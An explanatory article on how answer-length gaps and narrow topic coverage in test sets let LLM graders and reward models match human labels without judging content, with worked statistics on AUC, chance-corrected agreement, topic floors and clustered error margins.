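# How topic clustering and answer length let LLM graders score well without judging content

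## What is an LLM grader, and what is a shortcut?

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or labels another model's answers. Given a question and an answer, it returns a verdict such as "acceptable", or a mark out of ten. Most research papers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use graders to compare models, label data and supply the feedback from which other models learn, so errors in the verdicts spread. They usually check a grader by running it on answers that people have already labelled and counting the matches. A high count is weaker evidence of good grading if the acceptable answers happen to be longer than the unacceptable ones, or come mostly from different topics, because the grader can then match the labels without judging what the answers say.

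People use LLM graders because the alternatives are slow or crude. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) describe three in *Judging the Judges*. Software that looks for an exact match with a reference answer rejects correct answers that use other words. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, but they cover a narrower range of abilities and increasingly differ from how people use language models. Human graders remain the standard but are too expensive for routine work. A language model costs little per answer and can be switched to a new task by changing the prompt. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, report that LLM grading has spread from computer science into the social sciences. They also worry that evaluation has become so easy that people run it without specifying what they want to measure.

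### Prompted graders, trained graders and reward models

A prompted grader works from instructions alone. Thakur and colleagues, for example, gave their graders a prompt containing a question, some reference answers and a model's response, and asked for a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Most of these graders had not been adjusted for the task. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that this approach is attractive because the criteria are in the prompt and a developer can change them at will, but that verdicts may shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the responses.

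A trained grader is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been adjusted by developers using labelled answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus as examples. The boundary between trained and prompted graders is not entirely sharp, since Prometheus also takes a user's rubric and a reference answer in its prompt, as *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes.

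Reward models are trained graders that return a number and usually no explanation. In the design that *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) describes, developers add a layer on top of a language model and train it to output one score for the quality of a response. The training data typically consist of pairs, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$ to the same question $q$. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the model's scores $R$ imply a probability that people prefer the first answer,

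$$P(a^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes this probability up. The formula contains nothing about why people preferred $a^+$. Any property that separates preferred from rejected answers in the data will do, and word count is such a property if the preferred answers are longer.

Graders also differ in whether they score one answer at a time (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric. A pairwise grader comparing two answers to the same question cannot use topic as a shortcut, because both answers share it, but it can still use length. A pointwise grader scores answers to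 many different questions, so it can use both topic and length as substitutes for quality.

### How people test a grader

A grader test set is a collection of questions and answers with labels that the developer trusts. Thakur and colleagues built theirs from 400 trivia questions and the responses of nine models. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it. On 1,200 sample answers, three human judges agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Medical answers take more work to label. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently decided whether each of 159 responses met each criterion of a rubric, and their majority vote became the trusted label.

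Suppose a developer assembles a test set of 400 answers to questions on five topics. Human labellers have judged 200 of the answers acceptable and 200 unacceptable. The median acceptable answer is 200 words long, and the median unacceptable answer is 120. This difference between the two length distributions is called a length gap, and nobody planned it.

Accuracy is the share of the 400 answers on which the grader's label matches the trusted one. An accuracy figure means little unless one knows what random guessing would score, which here is 50%. For reward models, accuracy is usually calculated over pairs of answers. In *RewardBench* (2024), the model scores each answer separately and is right when the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing also yields 50%. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model must pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%.

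When a grader outputs scores, accuracy on single answers depends on where the developer puts the cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that choice. It is the chance that a randomly picked acceptable answer scores above a randomly picked unacceptable one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

The example has 200 × 200 = 40,000 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Almost all of these pairs join answers to different questions, unlike the pairs in *RewardBench*. A score that depended only on topic could therefore raise AUC without improving accuracy on same-question pairs.

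Plain accuracy also flatters a grader when one label is common. If 90% of answers are acceptable, a program that prints "acceptable" every time is 90% accurate. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement $p_e$ that one would expect from label frequencies alone from the observed agreement $p_o$:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share this formula but differ in $p_e$. If people accept a share $p$ of the answers and the grader accepts a share $q$, kappa uses $p_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Pi first averages the two shares, $m = (p+q)/2$, and uses $p_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$. The program that always prints "acceptable" gets a kappa of exactly 0 and a pi of about −0.05. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa's baseline adjusts for the difference between $p$ and $q$, which is part of the disagreement they want to measure. In their study, Llama-3 8B agreed with people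 on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

The clinical benchmark instead handles unequal labels by computing F1 separately for each label and averaging the two results. F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives. The benchmark then judges the grader's score against the physicians' own scores.

These corrections account only for guessing from label frequencies, not for relying on length or topic. In the balanced 400-answer set, $p$ is 0.5, so kappa's $p_e$ is 0.5 whatever the grader does, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. A grader that reached 75% accuracy by counting words would get a kappa of 0.5, the same as one that reached 75% by reading carefully. Chehbouni and colleagues make the general point that agreement with a reference captures only one aspect of a measurement's validity.

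### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. In its main toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked on the original layout too, since the moons were smaller. When the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, rules based on shape, location and pixel count all score well, so the score doesn't show which one the network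 learned.

A medical example from the same article is closer to the topic problem. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate. In the same way, if the share of acceptable answers varies by topic, a grader can score well on a test set by recognising each answer's topic.

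The condition on the data is easy to state. Write $Y$ for the label and $A$ for a feature of the item, such as its topic or its length. The feature is informative about the label when

$$P(Y \mid A) \neq P(Y)$$

for some value of $A$. In the 400-answer set the probability that an answer is acceptable is 0.5 before one knows anything about it. A feature that moves this to 0.7 is informative. A feature that leaves it at 0.5 for every value is useless on its own, although it may still help in combination with others. Length is a surface feature, meaning that software can measure it without understanding the answer.

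How strict should one be about this? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest line: in a test of language understanding, no single simple feature should carry any information about the label. Even the word "amazing" in a film review should not, since a competent reader knows it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They also model how such correlations get into data. Suppose that half of all long answers are acceptable, and that whoever assembles the dataset discards each long unacceptable answer with probability $r$. Among the long answers that remain, the acceptable share is

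$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way makes the estimate vary less around two thirds but does not bring it back to one half.

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this standard catches too much. In natural language nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, and many of these correlations are harmless. Eisenstein's test is causal and depends on whether changing the feature would change the correct label. If reviewers in some dataset happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but swapping in another dish would usually leave the verdict the same. Swapping "amazing" for "greasy" would change it. Correlations like the one with "pizza" are the ones to remove, and recognising them takes knowledge of the subject. For graders, length is hard to classify by this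 test. Padding a wrong answer with repetition does not make it acceptable, but deleting a necessary step from a good answer makes it both shorter and worse. A feature's correlation with the label is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but not enough to establish one.

### The language-inference datasets

Researchers found the problem on a large scale in 2018, in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers built the SNLI dataset of about 570,000 pairs by reading image captions and writing three hypotheses for each caption, one per label.

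Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to produce contradictions. Their neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, although the dataset's makers weren't interested in length. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

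A partial-input baseline is a simple classifier that sees only part of the input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran one on ten inference datasets. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them but gained nothing on some of the others, so the flaw is common but not inevitable. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that labels can also be predicted from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses.

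### A permitted shortcut and a used one

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading inference models relied heavily on these give-aways. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected that this did not follow. A partial-input baseline shows only that a model could succeed without the premise, so they tested whether a particular model does. They took items that a simple classifier had got right, mostly from half the input, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, leaving the give-away sentence untouched. A model that relied on the give-away would repeat the old label. Their full-input model, trained on the flawed data, gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the other, neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness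 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The claim that a dataset permits a length shortcut needs different evidence from the claim that a grader uses it. We can establish the first without running any grader. To support the second, we have to change the length of answers, or look at cases where length misleads, and see what happens to the grader's verdicts.

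A dataset can permit a shortcut that a grader doesn't use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a grader must read a log of an AI agent's actions and find the step that caused its failure. In 310 of 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so the rule "pick the last step that contains reasoning" was 99.7% accurate regardless of what the reasoning said. Three prompted graders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, scored between 56% and 59% on the same logs. When Xu and Gao added a filler sentence to every later step, only one of the 536 correct verdicts at the old stopping point moved to the new one. These graders did not use the shortcut, but graders trained on the same labels came to depend on it.

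A prompted grader has learned nothing from the test set, but it can still take shortcuts because of tendencies from its earlier training. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes one of them, verbosity bias, in which longer responses get higher ratings than shorter ones of similar quality. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests for others by attaching irrelevant details, such as an author's age, to answers whose text stays the same. Verbosity bias would raise a grader's accuracy on the 400-answer set, because the acceptable answers there are longer. The same bias would lower its accuracy on a set where the acceptable answers were shorter, even though its ability to judge content would be the same.

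### The conflict subset

The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to look at the conflict subset of a test set, which is the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues made an early version by splitting the inference test sets into "Easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because items that a simple classifier gets wrong can also be difficult for other reasons.

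Xu and Gao call accuracy on such a subset "residual accuracy", and one of their results shows why it is worth computing. On a benchmark of 163 failures, a classifier given only the words of one turn at a time got 82 right, and so did GPT-4.1, which was given everything up to that point. But only 36 of their correct answers were on the same failures. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 (57%) of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it was not copying the classifier's cue. Measuring residual accuracy requires enough items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the logs where reasoning stopped at the fault, the rule failed on only one of 311, which is too few to measure accuracy.

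One possible rule for grading the 400 answers is "acceptable if longer than 160 words". The conflict subset for this rule contains the acceptable answers of 160 words or fewer and the unacceptable answers longer than 160 words. A grader that used only this rule would get every answer in the subset wrong. The size of the subset can't be calculated from the two median lengths, 200 and 120 words, because it depends on how widely the lengths spread around them.

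## How well can a grader score from answer length alone?

A rule that uses only word count can label about 70% of the 400 answers correctly. This figure is calculated from the median lengths of 200 and 120 words and a simple model of how widely lengths vary around them.

### The calculation

Answer lengths are usually lopsided, with many moderate answers and a few very long ones. Taking logarithms makes them more symmetrical. Suppose, then, that the natural logarithm of the word count follows a normal distribution for each label, with mean $\mu_+$ for acceptable answers, mean $\mu_-$ for unacceptable ones, and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both. The distance between the two distributions is

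$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}.$$

Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, call this quantity the discriminability index. Perception researchers use it to describe how well an observer can tell two kinds of stimulus apart. In this model the mean log-length is the logarithm of the median length, so the numerator is ln 200 − ln 120, or about 0.51. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $d$ is about 1.02. About two thirds of the acceptable answers then have between 121 and 330 words, and about two thirds of the unacceptable ones have between 73 and 198, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

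Let $p$ be the share of answers that are acceptable, and let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's log-length exceeds the midpoint of the two means. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-dz}}.$$

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) uses an equivalent formula to model police searches. With balanced labels, the probability that an answer is acceptable passes one half at the midpoint, $z = 0$, which corresponds to a length of $\sqrt{200 \times 120}$, or about 155 words. The best length rule therefore accepts every answer longer than that. Based on length alone, a 300-word answer has a 79% chance of being acceptable.

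The cutoff lies $d/2$ standard deviations below the acceptable mean and $d/2$ above the unacceptable one. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, the rule gets a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of each group right:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d/2) = \Phi(0.51) \approx 0.695.$$

That is about 278 of the 400 answers, which leaves 122 in the conflict subset. A cutoff of 160 words does almost exactly as well, so a grader can benefit from the gap without finding the best cutoff.

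For the AUC, subtract the log-length of a random unacceptable answer from that of a random acceptable one. The difference has mean $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so it is positive with probability

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.72) \approx 0.765.$$

This is also the accuracy of "pick the longer answer" on randomly drawn pairs. The rule can be more accurate when both answers respond to the same question, because some questions call for long answers whoever writes them, and comparing answers within a question cancels that effect. If the log-lengths within a pair have correlation $\rho$, the accuracy becomes $\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\big)$. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 85%.

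The normal model is an approximation. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) tested it on 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each. A normal distribution of log-lengths fitted the responses for 60.3% of the prompts, while a heavier-tailed distribution fitted 93.1%. Each fit used repeated answers to one prompt, whereas a test set mixes many questions. A developer who has the actual word counts doesn't need a model, because software can compute the AUC of length directly and try every cutoff.

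### How the score changes with the data

The table keeps the unacceptable median at 120 words and $\sigma$ at 0.5, with balanced labels.

| Median acceptable answer (words) | $d$ | Best cutoff (words) | Best accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.83 | 190 | 82.0% | 0.902 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 155 | 69.5% | 0.765 |
| 160 | 0.58 | 139 | 61.3% | 0.658 |
| 140 | 0.31 | 130 | 56.1% | 0.586 |
| 120 | 0 | none | 50.0% | 0.500 |

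The spread of answer lengths matters as much as the gap between the medians. With medians of 200 and 120, halving $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best accuracy to 85%, and doubling it to 1 lowers it to 60%.

A grader can also beat chance using length alone when both labels have the same median length. Das and Geisler point out that two normal distributions with the same mean can still be told apart if their spreads differ, because the best rule then uses two cutoffs. Suppose the medians are equal, but $\sigma$ is 0.3 for acceptable answers and 0.6 for unacceptable ones. A rule that accepts middling lengths and rejects very short and very long answers is right 66% of the time, although the AUC of length is exactly 0.5.

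If 320 of the 400 answers are acceptable, a grader that accepts everything scores 80%. By the formula above, the best cutoff falls from 155 words to about 79, because only very short answers are more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. Using this cutoff gives 81.5% accuracy, just 1.5 points more than accepting everything. The AUC stays at 0.765 because it compares pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, so the number of each doesn't affect it. Length may therefore add little accuracy over always choosing the most common label, even when acceptable answers are substantially longer than unacceptable ones.

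When the unacceptable answers are the longer ones, $d$ is negative. The rule "acceptable if shorter than 155 words" then scores the same 69.5%, but a grader that still favours long answers would score 30.5% with that cutoff. Wrong answers to factual questions are often longer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers from two small open models tended to be longer, and raw length detected them with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73 across three datasets. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, so part of this pattern may come from how it grades long answers.

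*HalluCXR* (2026) reports a stronger effect in descriptions of chest X-rays, where length predicted invented findings with an AUC of 0.782. The share of responses with invented content fell from 59.1% in the shortest fifth to 34.6% in the next, then reached 97.3% in the longest. One model's brief outputs raised the share in the shortest fifth. For narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length did not predict invented content (AUC 0.449).

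### Where length gaps come from

*CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 13 open models. Lengths varied considerably between models, and also between repeated answers from the same model. If the wordier models supply most of the acceptable answers in a grading dataset, it will have an unintended length gap between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

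Huang, He and colleagues (2026) document such a case in *Long-form RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests reward models on long answers. They collected responses from more than 15 models and discarded any under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For four of the five subsets, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each question and scored the responses. Huang and colleagues then picked one response at random as "chosen", took three lower-scoring ones as "rejected", and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the chosen response better than all three. In the fifth subset, mathematical reasoning, they labelled responses by whether the solution was correct. A large share of the chosen responses came from proprietary models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models.

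| Subset | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answers based on retrieved text | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |
| All | 3,208 | 2,741 | 17% |

The overall figure of 17% understates the problem because the reasoning responses are so long, and so similar in length, that they dominate the average. The gaps within subsets matter more, since a reward model on this benchmark only compares responses to the same question.

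With a 55% length gap, picking the longest of the four responses would be right about 51% of the time if log-lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 41% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.8. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, which had helped produce the labels, picked the chosen response in 59.6% of the groups in that subset.

Huang and colleagues argue that the gap need not reflect a bias towards verbosity, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information. This may well explain the gap, but a reward model could still exploit it without checking whether the extra text is useful. The gap is smallest for mathematical problems, the only subset whose labels came from a correctness check instead of a language model's judgment. This hints that the graders contributed to the other gaps, though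 mathematical problems differ from essays in many other ways.

Reference answers create a length gap in the opposite direction because people tend to write them briefly. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that, across several datasets, model responses were substantially longer than reference answers in almost all cases. On two sets of questions whose reference answers averaged under ten tokens, the responses ranged from 20 to about 1,500 tokens. If a developer labels the reference answers acceptable and adds wrong answers from a model, the unacceptable answers will be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports longer wrong answers in HaluEval, a dataset of invented errors.

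In safety data, the length gap comes from refusals, which take one sentence, while fulfilling a request takes several paragraphs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, gave nine models 510 harmful prompts and reported average lengths for four kinds of response. GPT-4o's complete answers were 13 times as long as its outright refusals. If log-lengths had a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, word count alone could sort an equal mix of the two with more than 99% accuracy.

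Real mixtures of responses are harder to sort by length, because many safe responses decline the request and then offer advice. When these are counted as safe, GPT-4o's unsafe responses are about four times as long as its safe ones, and Claude 3's are about twice as long. Pooling models makes sorting harder still, since GPT-4o's refusals with advice are about as long as Claude 3's complete harmful answers. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that tested newer models, responses that failed were also generally longer than those that passed, most clearly for Grok 4.1.

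The direction reverses for harmless requests that only sound dangerous, where the acceptable response is to help. On *RewardBench*, which includes both kinds of request, the reward model UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher in only 18% of pairs about dangerous requests but scored the helpful response higher in 94.8% of pairs about harmless ones. A bias toward either compliance or long text would produce this pattern.

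Editing is the last common source of length differences. Suppose a developer makes each unacceptable answer by deleting an eighth of a good one. The median lengths barely differ, and with $\sigma$ at 0.5, $d$ is only 0.27 and the AUC of length is 0.57. But if the test pairs each original with its own edited copy, a grader that picks the longer answer is right every time. If the developer adds false material instead, picking the shorter answer is right every time. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test of whether reward models detect a planted error. Whenever they inserted a false or harmful passage into one copy of a response, they inserted a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in the other.

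In some preference datasets, chosen and rejected responses are close in length. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone cannot separate them. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each and found the chosen response only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones. The longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of the prompts, which *PIKA* takes as a sign that length was not the dominant factor. However, a random pick would be the longest only 20% of the time, so length carries some information in that dataset.

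### Why a high score cannot identify a length rule

Two graders could each label 320 of the 400 answers correctly, for an accuracy of 80%, but differ in how much they rely on length. The first reads carefully, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. It gets about 222 of the 278 answers right where the 155-word rule works, and 98 of the 122 where the rule fails. The second relies heavily on length. It gets 264 of the 278 right but only 56 of the 122, which is worse than guessing. The second grader would do much worse on answers without a length gap, but a reader couldn't tell this from the 80% accuracy alone.

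Length can also help a grader choose between two responses. In the preference data in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the longer response is preferred in 58% of pairs. A reward model can therefore raise its overall accuracy by favouring length, but this lowers its accuracy on the other 42%. For this reason, the paper reports accuracy separately for the two groups.

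More elaborate scoring methods can also rely on length. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Eigenscore, which detects wrong answers by measuring how consistent a model's internal activity is across several responses. On answers from the model Mistral, Eigenscore reached an average AUC of 0.694, while the length of a single answer reached 0.693. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.894, so much of what it measured may have been length rather than consistency.

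Some developers create the quality difference themselves. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality, then asked practising attorneys to compare the results. The attorneys' preferences matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Suppose that in another dataset built this way, the better version were also the longer one in 99% of comparisons. A program that always picked the longer version would score 99%. A grader with the same score might judge legal work very well or might only be counting words, and only the 1% of comparisons where the better version was shorter could show which.

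## How does narrow topic coverage raise a grader's score?

Narrow topic coverage can let a grader match the labels by recognising topics, just as a length gap lets it match them by counting words. It also causes three other problems. The same words, or nearly the same answers, may appear in both a trained grader's training data and its test data. Hundreds of answers about a handful of topics carry less independent information than the same number spread across many topics. And a score on those few topics doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on any others.

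Predictable labels and repeated material can raise a grader's score. A shortage of independent information doesn't change the score on average but makes it noisier, so a developer who tries several graders and keeps the best is more likely to have picked one that got lucky. Missing topics don't change the score, but they limit what a developer can conclude from it.

### When topic predicts the label

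Suppose the 400 answers cover five topics, with 80 answers each. The human labellers accepted 90% of the answers about cooking, 80% of those about travel, 50% for history, 20% for tax and 10% for medicine. That still makes 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable answers. A program that knows only the topic does best by giving every answer the more common label in its topic. Its accuracy is the topic-majority score,

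$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \max(n_t^+,\, n_t^-),$$

where $n_t^+$ and $n_t^-$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers in topic $t$, and $N$ is the total. Here it is (72 + 64 + 40 + 64 + 72)/400, or 78%. Ranking the answers by their topic's acceptable share gives an AUC of 0.85.

A trained grader can learn these shares from its training labels. A prompted grader isn't trained on those labels, but its score can still rise by accident, for example if it marks medical and tax answers more strictly than cooking answers.

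*Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same measure to a different task, telling original German text from German translated out of Spanish. The corpus was 42,000 paragraphs from the European Parliament, half original and half translated. The paragraphs had no topic labels, so the researchers used software to group them by vocabulary or meaning, trying between 2 and 500 groups. The topic-majority score, which they show is the same as the standard measure cluster purity, ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. They propose treating 0.62 as a "topic floor", by analogy with the background noise of an electronic circuit. A score no higher than the floor is no evidence that a classifier detects anything except topic. In the five-topic example the floor is 78%, so a grader with 80% accuracy exceeds it by only two points.

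Like the best length rule, the floor shows only what accuracy is possible on the data without reading the text, and a grader with 80% accuracy may still have read it. In Borah and colleagues' study, the best classifiers scored above 0.9. When the researchers replaced the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, accuracy fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, so those names explained little of the performance. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the "topics" reflected real signs of translation.

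The topic-majority score is also biased upward. Even if the labels had nothing to do with topic, one of the two labels would be slightly more common in each topic by chance, and the score for five topics of 80 answers would average about 54%. With 100 topics of four answers each, it would average 69%, and if every answer had its own topic, it would be 100%. A fair calculation therefore finds each topic's majority label on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another.

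The closest evidence about language models comes from *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025). Seo and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer factual questions and trained a classifier to predict whether each answer was correct. The classifier's only input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate, much smaller model, yet it reached an AUC of 0.83 on the ParaRel dataset. When they regrouped the data so that the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the AUC fell to 0.58. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, which was worse than always predicting the more common outcome (60%).

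A classifier that used Llama's internal state did better, with an AUC of 0.89 on the original data and 0.70 on new subject areas. A classifier could therefore achieve most of that 0.89 using the question alone. None of these classifiers is a grader, because they made their predictions before Llama had answered. But they predicted labels of "correct" or "incorrect", which are the kind of labels in a grader test set.

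Seo and colleagues suggest two causes of such correlations. A model may know more about science than about history. The labels can also be wrong. For example, ParaRel lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so another correct answer would count as wrong. If many of a subject's answer lists are incomplete, the model's answers on it will look worse than they are, and a grader that learns to reject answers on that subject will agree with the faulty labels.

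### Topic and length together

A grader can combine the two shortcuts. Suppose that the lengths follow the same distributions as before within each label, with medians of 200 and 120 words and $\sigma = 0.5$, whatever the topic. If $p_t$ is the acceptable share in topic $t$, the log-odds that an answer is acceptable are

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + dz,$$

where $d$ is about 1.02 and $z$ again measures how far the answer's log-length lies above the midpoint. The best rule accepts an answer when this sum is positive, so each topic has its own cutoff.

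| Topic | Acceptable share | Accuracy from topic alone | Best length cutoff (words) | Accuracy from topic and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 90% | 90% | 53 | 90.2% |
| Travel | 80% | 80% | 79 | 81.5% |
| History | 50% | 50% | 155 | 69.5% |
| Tax | 20% | 80% | 305 | 81.5% |
| Medicine | 10% | 90% | 454 | 90.2% |
| All | 50% | 78% | | 82.6% |

A program that uses only topic and length labels about 83% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.90. Length adds 4.6 points, 3.9 of which come from the history answers. In the other topics, length rarely changes the guess based on topic alone. For example, rejecting a cooking answer is the better guess only when it has fewer than 53 words. A grader that carefully judged content with 80% accuracy would score lower than this program.

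### Repeated words and repeated answers

A trained grader can also gain from narrow coverage even when exactly half the answers in every topic are acceptable. Suppose the set contains four models' answers to each of 100 questions, and the developer sets aside a random fifth of the answers for testing. More than 99% of the test answers will then have at least one other answer to the same question in the training data. If two models gave the same wrong date, and one of their answers is in the training data and the other in the test, the grader can learn from the first that answers containing this date are unacceptable. What it learns is true of that question but doesn't help it grade answers to questions missing from the training data.

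In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) measured this kind of overlap in a popular collection of real and fake news. The study tested classifiers that label articles, not LLM graders that judge answers, but the data can mislead in the same way. The collection contains 21,417 articles from Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. Verma trained simple classifiers that weigh individual words and word pairs, and found that 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

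Removing the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9865. It fell to 0.9814 when Verma also deleted the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. Even without the 1,000 most informative words, a classifier scored 0.926, because the two groups of articles differ throughout in house style and the classifiers had many other cues. The collection's "subject" field takes two values for real articles and six different ones for fake articles, so a classifier given only this field scored 1.000. The topic-majority score is also 100%.

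### Why 400 answers may be worth only 45

The usual margin of error treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. For a grader with 80% accuracy on 400 answers, the 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039,$$

or about 4 points either way. But a grader that misjudges one tax answer may well misjudge the next for the same reason. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between being right on one answer and being right on another from the same topic. With $m$ answers in each topic, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

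$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, gives this as a simple case of the Moulton factor. With $m = 80$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 8.9, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{8.9}$, to about 12 points either way, so the grader's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

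For a grader with 80% overall accuracy, a correlation of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is not extreme. With that correlation, 4,000 answers on the same five topics would give only as much information as 49 independent answers, and adding more could never raise that above 50. Four hundred answers spread evenly over 40 topics would give as much information as about 210 independent answers, enough for an interval of about 5 points either way.

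The wider interval applies when the five topics represent a larger population of topics. A developer who will use the grader only on these five, in the same proportions, can keep the narrower interval.

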